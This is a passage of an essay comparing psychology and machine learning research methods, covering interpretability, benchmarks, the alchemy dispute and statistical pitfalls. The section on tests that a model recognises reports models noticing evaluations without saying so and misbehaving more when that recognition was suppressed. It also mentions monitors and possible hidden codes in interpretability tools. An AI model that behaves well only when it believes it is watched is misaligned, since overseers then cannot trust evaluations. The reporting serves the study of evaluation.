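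More measurements also mean more chances to find something that isn't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan measures many small regions, and some will pass a statistical threshold by chance unless researchers correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. Even causal analyses can do this, so an experimenter who switches off one feature needs to check that switching off others doesn't have the same effect.

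### Partial explanations

Two of the leading teams have since changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems on which it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how these work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now puts more effort into research that could help with safety within 18 months.

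The change isn't a return to purely behavioural methods. Lindsey's reasons for it include a growing worry about those methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so someone who reads only the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic's researchers also look inside models to find out why a model did something harmful, much as accident investigators would.

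Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language is working reasonably well as a method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two extra copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn a list of numbers representing the model's activity into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to contain much of the information in the numbers.

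This training doesn't directly reward a description for being true or readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which the words don't mean what they seem to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and checked their main findings with independent methods. Lindsey writes that Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools of this type, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

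Some researchers are more hopeful about the original aim. In an early study of an image network, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that they would first have to separate these concepts, usually by training a second network. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that they misread the evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that early network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

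Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and practical tests have had mixed results so far. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If Cammarata is right, interpretability researchers can skip a difficult step, but they would still have to explain how a very large number of readable neurons work together.

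### What psychologists could reply

A psychologist could point out that the successes of the biological approach started with behaviour, since researchers knew about the copying and the wrong answers before they looked for the parts of the network responsible. Without a behaviour to explain, it is hard to know which facts about the parts matter.

Language models represent words as directions in a space with many dimensions, and Holtzman and colleagues describe how researchers noticed that these directions bunch together instead of spreading out evenly. Many took this for a defect and tried to fix it, but later studies suggested that the bunching may not limit the models and may even help them. The measurements of the network's parts were correct, but they couldn't show by themselves whether the bunching was a defect.

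The other reply is that theories of parts may not survive a change of architecture, as the Newformer thought experiment was meant to show. Simon and colleagues have some evidence against this. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models, although the similarity depends on how researchers measure it. If different architectures tend to learn similar things, a theory could still hold when the architecture changes. But explanations of specific parts, such as attention heads, would not apply to a network without them.

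Findings about behaviour don't last well either. Knowing that GPT-4 had trouble counting to 29 does little to help predict what the best models do now. The methods last longer, because anyone can give the same counting test to any model that reads text, whatever its internal structure.

Simon and colleagues treat physics, biology and psychology as three levels of one study, roughly parallel to Marr's, and expect all three to be necessary. Learning mechanics is the physics, mechanistic interpretability is the biology, and psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They also hope that the theory of training will explain how the mechanisms studied in interpretability arose, as evolution did for biology.

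This answer is sensible, but it fits some levels better than others. Experiments like the one on withheld answers, in which researchers explained a recognisable behaviour by changing part of the model, already connect biology and psychology. Physics and psychology are much further apart. Scaling laws can predict a model's loss, but nobody could have used them to predict that finetuning on insecure code would lead a model to recommend a hitman. "Psychology" is also only the name of a level here, so someone can study a model's goals and personality without assuming that tests designed for people are the best way to do it.

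### Who has access?

So far, "full access" has meant access to the weights. Holtzman and colleagues complained in 2023 that the companies behind models such as GPT-4 had never released them, often withdrew them, and changed them from one day to the next. The companies behind the most capable models still keep the weights private. Goel, Fraser-Taliente and their colleagues could look inside Claude because they were working with Anthropic. An outsider who studies the same model is in much the same position as a psychologist, and sometimes in a worse one:

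| Procedure | Person | Model with public weights | Closed model, studied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a test with no memory of the first time | No | Yes | Yes, until the company changes or withdraws the model |
| Record all internal activity | No | Yes | No |
| Change one internal part | Rarely and roughly | Yes | No |
| Train further, then go back to the original | No | Yes | Sometimes, through the company's own service |
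| Train again from the start on different data | No | Only if the model is small enough to afford | No |

Researchers can study models with public weights instead, but they can't be sure that the results apply to closed ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor testingthewaters (2026) welcomes recent work on readable neurons but regrets that nobody outside the companies knows whether it applies to models with unpublished architectures. The writer thinks at least some of it probably does.

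Cost limits which experiments researchers can run, even when they have the weights. Olsson and colleagues could change an architecture and train again because their networks were fairly small. Holtzman and colleagues estimated that training a model like GPT-3 would cost about half a million dollars in computing alone, and expected that researchers would never be able to vary everything they needed to in such models. Finetuning is a cheaper substitute, and Betley and colleagues used it to discover emergent misalignment. It shows what further training does to a finished model, but not how the original training shaped that model.

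When a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer repeat any experiment on it, and the next model may be quite different. Psychologists rarely face this problem in this form. They can often invite a participant back after ten years, and they can test other people if that participant has moved away.

### Tests that a model recognises

Holtzman and colleagues also wrote that researchers can experiment on models "without observer effects". This is true in one sense, because a researcher can start every trial with a fresh copy of the model, while a person may remember an earlier test or get tired.

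People also behave differently when they realise they are in an experiment. The psychologist Martin Orne described this problem in 1962. In one of his studies, participants spent hours adding up numbers and then tearing up each finished sheet, apparently because they assumed an experiment must have a point. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues from which participants can infer an experiment's purpose and what the experimenter expects. Testing a fresh copy of a network doesn't remove such cues from the prompt.

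There is now good evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its internal activity during tests into text and found cases in which it recognised that it was being evaluated but didn't mention this in its output. Nanda describes a related case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. By simply comparing its internal activity on different prompts, Anthropic's researchers found patterns that went with this recognition. When they suppressed the patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Suppressing a pattern can have other effects too, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret, but the result suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

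The comparison with Orne holds only in general terms. He thought participants mostly wanted to help the experimenter and contribute to science. A model may have no such motive, since training could have linked good behaviour to prompts that look like tests. In both cases, behaviour during the test may not be a good guide to behaviour elsewhere.

One of Orne's remedies was to ask participants afterwards what they had thought the experiment was about. Researchers can ask a model too, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it, as the case of Opus 4.6 shows. With access to the weights, they can look for that recognition during the test and even rerun the test with the recognition suppressed, which no psychologist can do with a person. Researchers without that access have to make their tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

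## Is machine learning fundamentally an applied discipline?

Bell and Kampman describe psychology as an "empirical and theoretical discipline" with possible applications in psychiatry and medicine, but machine learning as applied "even at its most scientific". Their description of machine learning largely fits how its researchers judge each other's work, but only partly fits their aims. Much of psychology is also applied, and medicine, an applied field, relies on many of the same methods as psychology.

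Suppose a network for reading X-rays often misses small fractures. Its developers can add more X-rays of small fractures to the training data, or try a different architecture, and see whether the next version misses fewer. If they instead spent a year working out why the old version missed them, it might no longer be in use by the time they finished. A psychologist studying why people overlook things can't build a redesigned human mind to fix the problem. So a method for explaining failures might be essential in psychology and a waste of time in machine learning.

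This argument relies on three claims about machine learning: its researchers aim to build useful systems, they judge work by performance, and they study artefacts, which they can change when the results disappoint them. A field can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. People who write chess programs judge them by performance, though the programs aren't especially useful. Chemists often make a new compound just to learn how it behaves.

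### How performance became the standard

In AI's early decades, its main American funder, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), asked for little proof of progress. DARPA, which pays for research with possible military uses, gave large grants to a few universities with few conditions. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe programme managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work and looked for signs of nervousness when researchers presented it. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of language-technology researchers, one veteran called this "patient money" and recalled that the measure of performance was "Oh my God it does that?"

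By the mid-1980s, AI researchers had failed to keep many of their promises, and they still disagreed about whether to imitate the brain, the mind or formal logic. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Each team's program would transcribe recordings that were new to it. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods.

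The first contest, in 1987, was between a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical one from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed the statistical method as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly. The following year, with five more teams competing, it beat the rule-based program decisively. Other areas of AI soon adopted the format. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, assembled a public collection of datasets that let anyone compare learning algorithms on the same examples.

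The score on a modern benchmark is typically an average error over the test examples, as Freiesleben and Zezulka explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025):

error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of test examples, f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for example i, and yᵢ is the right answer. The function ℓ measures how far apart the two are. For MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, ℓ can be 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The best methods now misread about 13 of the 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 99.87%. The formula doesn't measure whether anyone needs those digits read, so a lower error improves performance but not necessarily usefulness.

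In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet easily won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. Koch and Peterson point out that its design was nearly the same as a 1989 network's, but it had 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. They analysed 90,000 AI papers from 1993 to 2018 and found that publications on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while research on other methods stagnated. In their view, benchmarks had turned AI researchers into engineers who worked on specific tasks and no longer had to agree on a theory of intelligence.

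Researchers still largely justify a new method by showing that it beats the best existing score, a practice Freiesleben and Zezulka call the "iron rule" of machine learning. Companies care about scores too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single reasoning benchmark.

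This history is strong evidence that machine learning researchers judge work by performance, but work judged that way can still be science. The early speech contests helped show whether explicit rules or statistics cope better with the ambiguity of real speech, which years of argument had not settled. Benchmarks have also spread to basic research. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that predicted the structure of proteins far better than earlier methods on a long-running benchmark. Sociologists have used a benchmark to investigate how predictable young people's lives are, and all the models did badly, which was itself an interesting result.

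Performance also depends on test conditions. Dotan and Milli (2020) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that when neural networks became popular, researchers increasingly compared methods under the conditions that suit networks best, with large datasets and a lot of computing power. Other methods can do better with less data. A small clinic with a few hundred patient records might therefore be better off with a method that does badly on the leading benchmarks.

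### What influential papers are for

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, examined what authors say in favour of their own work. They went through more than 3,500 sentences by hand from the 100 most cited papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and noted every quality the authors presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalisation (doing well on new data or tasks) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%.

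The researchers also recorded whether the authors connected their project to a need in society:

| Connection to a need in society | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| None mentioned | 68% |
| Mentioned but not justified | 17% |
| Justified to some extent | 11% |
| Justified rigorously | 4% |

Bell and Kampman's description fits the first set of figures much better than the second. Nearly all the authors valued performance, but about two-thirds mentioned no practical need. They usually appealed instead to the needs of other researchers, such as faster training on large datasets or a better understanding of why a technique works. They resemble engineers who improve a tool without a particular application in mind.

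Authors can have a use in mind without mentioning it, and their employers may have one even if the authors don't. The share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. The sample is small, ends before the boom in large language models, and consists of the most cited papers, which may not be typical.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) covered far more papers in less depth. It used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Abstracts in computer vision tended to emphasise performance, generalisability and novelty, which agrees with the smaller study. In fields that combine computing with another subject, such as computational biology, the emphasis on both understanding and performance grew over time,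 so authors don't seem to have to choose between them. Word counts only show how authors present their work, and authors who expect reviewers to care about performance have a good reason to mention it.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 two prominent researchers argued in public about how much it matters that neural networks work without anyone knowing why. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS) for an influential older paper he wrote with Recht, said, "Machine learning has become alchemy." He offered this as an alternative to the popular analogy that machine learning was the new electricity. *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)* (2017), a forum post quoting the talk, records his complaint that researchers were applying "brittle optimization techniques" to problems they didn't understand. He also said he missed the conference's "rigor police".

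In comparing machine learning to alchemy, Rahimi was not saying that machine learning doesn't work, since alchemists made many useful discoveries. But according to *Google AI Expert*, a Live Science article, he added that alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold and cure diseases with leeches.

Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting in his written reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, and added, "But never mind that: It's wrong!" He agreed that understanding was good and called it "the very purpose of many of us" at the conference. But he thought that inventing new methods, and even "new tricks", was another important goal, and that engineers had almost always built things before theorists could explain them. He likened using only methods with a good theory to looking for lost car keys under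 a streetlight. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) took its title from this analogy.

So both men assumed that the field should try to understand networks. They disagreed about whether understanding had to keep up with invention. People who side with LeCun usually cite the steam engine. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for about a century when the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked what was the most work that a given amount of heat could produce. His answer led to thermodynamics, one of the most general theories in physics. Preetum Nakkiran makes the same point about bridges in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a collection of interviews. People built bridges long before they had a full theory of solid mechanics.

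Theory can also come before technology. Andrew Gordon Wilson notes in the same collection that satellite navigation depends on general relativity, though nobody had that use in mind when Einstein proposed the theory. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that in traditional sciences reliable technology typically comes out of theory, which is nearly the opposite of LeCun's claim. Since there are good examples of both, the fact that networks currently work better than anyone can explain doesn't settle whether the people who build them are practicing a science.

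Rahimi wanted more understanding partly for practical reasons, because he thought AI had become too important in society for researchers to develop it carelessly. In 2018 he and several colleagues recommended removing an algorithm's parts one at a time to find out which ones matter, and running sanity checks on the results. Langley had recommended similar experiments thirty years earlier because he thought machine learning was an experimental science, while Rahimi arrived at much the same advice by thinking about what people would use the systems for.

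### Research for the sake of understanding

Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, trace the field to three traditions. Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists prove results about learning methods, but often have to simplify so much that the proofs don't apply to real systems. Software engineers build systems that work, but their experiments may reveal little about other uses. Applied statisticians design experiments and ask how far the results generalise. People who call machine learning fundamentally applied are treating the engineers' tradition as the one that defines the field.

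Machine learning reviewers seem to have undervalued purely experimental work. Herrmann and colleagues quote a 2022 complaint by Nakkiran and Mikhail Belkin that the main conferences gave little recognition to good experimental science that "neither proves a theorem nor improves an application". Reviewers often asked for an improvement to an application or a theoretical justification for the experiments.

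Most experimental psychology would fail this test. A study showing that people misjudge probabilities proves no theorem and needn't improve anything. I think the test is better evidence for Bell and Kampman's reservation than the popularity of benchmarks, because it suggests that machine learning reviewers undervalued the kind of work that most resembles psychology. However, the evidence consists mainly of two experienced researchers' observations. It also implies that people were doing such experiments and submitting them for review.

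The problem has not gone away. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, still finds the field divided between attempts to top the rankings and theorems about idealised networks. The alternative Diaz-Rodriguez recommends is to start with an idea about how networks learn, work out what it would look like in a real network, and design an experiment to look for that. One example starts from the mathematics of extremely wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. The output f for an input x is then very close to

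f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ are the starting weights, w are the current weights, and ∇f contains the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The output is then a linear function of the weights, which is much easier to analyse than the original network.

Real networks aren't infinitely wide, so the formula could easily have been irrelevant to them. If it does apply, a real network should behave like its linear version early in training. The match should be closer for wider networks and fade as the network develops new internal features. In 2019 researchers trained several kinds of image network alongside their linear versions and found the expected match early in training. The finding didn't make any network better at recognising images. Similarly, the researchers who found a representation of the board inside OthelloGPT were not trying to improve Othello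 play, and the proponents of learning mechanics want a general theory as well as practical advice.

The political scientist Donald Stokes argued in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) that it is a mistake to place research on a single line from basic to applied. He asked two separate questions: whether the researchers want fundamental understanding, and whether they have a use in mind. Louis Pasteur's answer to both was yes, since he worked on practical problems such as spoiled fermentation and helped to found microbiology in the process. Stokes called this use-inspired basic research. Both psychology and machine learning have examples of each kind:

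| Kind of research | Stokes's example | In psychology | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, with no particular use in mind | Niels Bohr on the atom | How people find a red circle among other shapes | What OthelloGPT represents |
| Understanding, with a use in mind | Louis Pasteur on microbes | Why eyewitnesses misremember | Why the best learning rate depends on a network's width |
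| A use, without a search for deeper understanding | Thomas Edison on electric lighting | A test for selecting pilots | Adjusting a model until it tops a ranking |

The fields probably differ in how much of their research falls into each row. This is a much weaker claim than saying that machine learning is "fundamentally applied", and the proportions could change with funding and fashion.

### An object that people can change

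A more lasting difference is in what the two fields study. When people do worse on a memory test than a theory predicts, psychologists have to revise the theory or question the test, whereas deep learning researchers usually respond to a network's poor performance by revising the network. Dotan and Milli describe how researchers committed to neural networks respond to a weakness by changing settings such as the number of layers, or by concluding that the network needs more data or computing power.

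This makes it harder to say what a theory of deep learning should cover. Nakkiran points out that it can't cover every possible network, because some networks can imitate any computer program, and the theory would then have to explain all of computation. A theory of only the architectures in use today would be too narrow, since next year's best design may not be among them. Researchers want a theory of all the "reasonable" architectures, including those not yet invented, but no one has defined that set. Psychologists also disagree about definitions, but they can at least point to the people they want to explain.

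The minds that psychologists study aren't completely fixed either. Teachers and therapists deliberately change how people think, often with psychologists' help, but they do it slowly, and the next generation starts with much the same kind of brain.

Being able to change a network can also help researchers understand it. Olsson and colleagues altered an architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, in order to test an explanation. An engineer might have made the same change to improve a product. So the fact that networks are artefacts affects how long a finding stays relevant, but doesn't settle whether studying them is science or engineering.

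### Psychology's applied side

Bell and Kampman use "psychology" to mean a range of fields from social and experimental psychology to cognitive neuroscience. This leaves out most clinical, educational and occupational psychology. They therefore compare the research branches of psychology with the whole of machine learning, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is.

Historians often date experimental psychology from the laboratory that Wilhelm Wundt opened in Leipzig in 1879, and Wundt's aims were theoretical. Mental testing had more practical origins. In 1905 Alfred Binet and a colleague published a test to identify French schoolchildren who needed special help. During the First World War, American psychologists tested about 1.7 million army recruits, and schools and employers eagerly bought similar tests afterwards.

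This work influenced how psychologists did research as well as where they found jobs. The historian Kurt Danziger argued in *Constructing the Subject* (1990) that early experimenters often studied a few individuals closely, and that American psychologists turned to comparing the averages of large groups partly because school administrators wanted that kind of information. If he is right, applied work did much to shape one of the most familiar methods in academic psychology.

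The American Psychological Association recognises psychology as both a science and a profession. It was founded in 1892 to advance the science, and added the profession and human welfare to its aims in 1945, when it merged with an association of applied psychologists. Official US occupational statistics emphasise the applied side. They list clinical and counselling, school, and industrial-organisational psychologists separately, and group the rest under "all other". They make psychology look more applied than it is, because they count many academic psychologists as university teachers.

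Koch and Peterson think that most sciences contain both basic and applied projects, and that people evaluate the two kinds differently. They still see AI as unusual. Applied researchers generally draw on a basic branch of their field, as vaccine developers draw on immunology, but AI researchers turned to benchmarks after their attempt at a basic science of intelligence had largely failed. Psychology has long had a research branch in which a finding can count as important without being useful. Machine learning's equivalent is newer and, if Nakkiran and Belkin are right, has been less respected.

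### Would an applied aim block the methods?

Medicine is a good test case because hardly anyone doubts that it is applied. Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher who also works on drug discovery, tells Goldblum and colleagues that doctors don't know exactly how most drugs work in the body, so they rely on randomised trials. Cho thinks people could approve deep learning systems for particular uses in a similar way. Psychologists run the same kind of experiment, which is useful here because it doesn't require a theory of the mechanism.

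Medical researchers also adopted preregistration, one of Bell and Kampman's main recommendations, before most psychologists did. From 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish clinical trials unless the researchers had registered them publicly in advance, whereas preregistration became common in psychology only in the following decade. If anything, medicine's applied aim strengthened the case for preregistration, since patients can die when a journal publishes a false positive. Bell and Kampman similarly write that the scientific method is most valuable in machine learning when people deploy a system, because its failures then have real consequences.

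An applied aim does change the research question. A hospital considering a network for reading X-rays needs to know whether its doctors will miss fewer fractures if they use it. A vision researcher may want to know which features of an image cause the network to miss a fracture. Both need a fair comparison, enough cases, and some protection against changing the analysis to get the answer they hoped for. Only the researcher needs an account of how the network processes images, though the hospital might benefit from one too. Cho notes that knowing a drug's mechanism helps predict which other patients it will work for. Knowing how a network processes images should likewise help a hospital predict whether it will work on patients unlike those in the trial.

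Machine learning is least like medicine in how quickly its products change. A drug is still the same molecule twenty years after its trial, but a company may replace a model within months. A careful trial could easily finish after the model has been replaced, so it helps if researchers can repeat the trial cheaply on the next one.

Some of psychology's methods have already been applied to benchmarking, the part of machine learning most concerned with performance. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a procedure from psychological and educational testing. Researchers first state what they want to conclude from a score, then list what would have to be true for the conclusion to follow, look for evidence on both sides, and narrow the conclusion if necessary. For instance, a good score on ImageNet supports the claim that a model will do well on new photographs from the same source, provided the test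 set is large, representative and independent of the model. The claim that researchers have made progress on image classification in general needs further evidence, such as results on other sets of images.

Regulators have a practical interest in getting this right because, as Eriksson and colleagues explain, the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Psychologists developed much of their theory of validity in similar circumstances, when schools and employers were using test scores to make decisions about people. So some of the methods that machine learning researchers most need come from applied psychology, which Bell and Kampman's contrast leaves out.

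## Do the two fields go wrong in the same ways?

Researchers in both fields try many things and publish what works, and this causes a good share of the errors the fields have in common. Hullman and colleagues compare the errors in detail, using arguments from hundreds of papers. Their psychology examples come mainly from social psychology experiments, and their machine learning examples mainly from classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They list errors but don't measure how common each one is, so their comparison needs to be read alongside other evidence.

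### Two studies from start to finish

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether reading a sad story makes people give more to charity, and a machine learning researcher has a new way of training models to answer questions about a passage.

The psychologist recruits 40 students and gives the sad story to half of them. Suppose the story does raise donations, but only by 0.2 standard deviations. With 20 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between them is √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32 standard deviations. The observed difference has to be about twice that, or 0.64, to be significant. The study can therefore detect the effect only by overestimating it at least threefold. Yet many psychologists seem to believe that an effect that is significant in a small sample is bound to stay significant in a larger one.

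A machine learning researcher who downloads a public dataset of 100,000 questions has less reason to worry about random noise. The usual problem is that the data don't represent the questions the model will be given later. For example, if the people who wrote the questions were looking at the passage they were asking about, they probably reused its words more than ordinary users would. Collecting another 100,000 questions in the same way would not reduce this bias. Psychologists have unrepresentative samples too, often students from rich Western countries, and a bigger sample of the same kind can make them more confident in a wrong answer.

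Next, each researcher chooses a model. The psychologist fits a regression with one number for the effect of the story, as if it affected everyone equally. The psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out that nearly everything in human affairs correlates slightly with everything else, which he called the "crud factor". Hullman and colleagues mention published claims that recent shark attacks, or whether a voter is menstruating, have large effects on how people vote. If many such effects were large, they would interact in complicated ways, making any one of them very hard to find reliably.

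The machine learning researcher doesn't need a correct theory of how people answer questions, because the aim is only to predict the answers. But the test score is a good guide to future performance only if future questions resemble those in the test. A network may learn a shortcut, such as choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The correlation behind the shortcut is real, like the correlations Meehl called crud, but it may disappear in a different set of questions. Two networks with the same test score can also perform very differently when conditions change.

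When analysing the results, the psychologist can choose among several reasonable ways to measure generosity and exclude participants, and can easily settle on the combination that gives a significant result without feeling dishonest. The machine learning researcher can do the same with settings, random seeds and scoring rules, and may, as Drummond complained, tune the new method more carefully than its rivals. In one case that Hullman and colleagues cite, enough tuning mostly eliminated the claimed differences between generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators. Some researchers also use the same examples to choose a model's settings and to measure its performance, which makes the reported score too high.

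Finally, the psychologist writes that sad stories make "people" more generous, although the study used only 40 students and one story. The machine learning researcher reports progress in "reading comprehension", although a model can do well on some tests of it without using the passage. Neither mentions how many other analyses or training runs came first.

### What selection does to a result

Suppose psychologists run twenty independent tests of effects that don't exist. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all twenty find nothing is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so there is a 64% chance of at least one false positive. If journals publish only significant results, readers will see the false positive without the nineteen or so tests that found nothing. Twenty analyses of the same data are less likely to produce a false positive, because their results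 tend to agree.

In machine learning, the corresponding mistake is to train the same model ten times and report the best score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance that all n of them fall below some value is the chance for a single score raised to the power n. From this we can calculate the average of the best score:

expected best of n = mean + cₙσ

For ten runs, c is about 1.54. If σ is 0.5 points, the best run is on average 0.77 points above the mean, even though the model has not improved.

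| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one false positive | Average inflation of the best score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.77 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1.25 |

A hundred attempts make a false discovery almost certain, but they inflate a score by little more than a point. How much the inflation matters depends on the size of the claimed improvement. An extra 0.77 points is trivial beside a gain of ten points, but could easily change the order of methods half a point apart.

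The variation is often larger than 0.5 points for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent configuration ten times on a well-known set of 500 software problems. One agent solved 23.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Its best run reached 26.4%, 2.5 points above the mean, compared with about 2.2 predicted by the formula. Across twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from a single run.

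Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words didn't make the runs identical. Small rounding differences and the way a server groups requests were enough to make an agent's runs diverge, usually very early in the task.

These figures also cover only repeated runs on the same 500 problems. If we drew a new set of 500 from the same source for each run, the score of an agent that solves 24% on average would have a standard deviation of √(0.24 × 0.76 / 500), about 1.9 points. Psychologists have a similar problem when they test many people with one story and ignore how much the result might depend on the story.

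An average over many tasks can be stable even when the individual results are not. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, the scores from five runs of the same mid-range model had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But the model passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Best scores can also hide differences in reliability. On an expense-claims task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, two models had the same best score of 0.80, but one of them could not repeat it.

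Companies have been able to select results deliberately. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

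Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much scores could differ by chance. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone could explain the difference, but a company could still have published the higher score. Two different versions of a model scored 1059 and 1097. Choosing the higher-scoring version may be sensible, but its score is still likely to be somewhat too high. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but this wouldn't explain why identical copies scored differently.

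### Claims that no new data could refute

Hullman and colleagues also argue that both fields publish claims that nobody could refute. For example, a psychologist's theory might predict that sad stories increase donations, but not by how much. A sceptic would have to show that the effect is exactly zero, which no experiment can do. If a second study finds nothing, the psychologist can reply that the students or the story were different, because the original paper never specified which people and stories the claim covered.

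Suppose a machine learning paper reports that a new method answers 90% of the questions in a dataset correctly. If the researchers counted properly, that will always be true of the method on that dataset. Other data usually can't contradict the result, because the dataset's creators rarely describe the population they sampled well enough for anyone to draw another sample.

Hullman and colleagues say that such a paper offers an "engineering artifact", a tool that other engineers may find useful, and that researchers too often confuse this with scientific knowledge. The researcher could make a scientific claim by saying, for example, that the method works because it stops models from relying on words that the question shares with the passage. Anyone could then test this by writing questions that share few words with their passages and checking whether the advantage over older methods grows.

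This criticism is right about the score, but too strong if it covers everything readers infer from the score. Most readers of a benchmark result conclude that one method is better than another at a certain kind of task. Researchers can test that conclusion by collecting similar data, though they seldom do.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

In the best-known attempt, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of labelled photographs. For ImageNet, they followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paying online workers to check the labels.

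Every model did worse on the new photographs. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model went from 83% to 72%. An obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent a decade adjusting their models to one set of test images, much as a psychologist might adjust an analysis to one set of participants. Recht and colleagues divided the change in the error rate, L, into three parts:

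L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

S is the old test set and D is the population of images it represents, while S′ and D′ are the new test set and its population. The first bracket measures how far researchers had adapted their models to the old images. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations. The third is chance variation in the new sample, which should be only about one percentage point either way with 10,000 images.

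To separate the first two, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models had benefited from more adjustment to the old images, so if that explained the drop, they should have lost much of their lead on the new ones. Their lead actually grew:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

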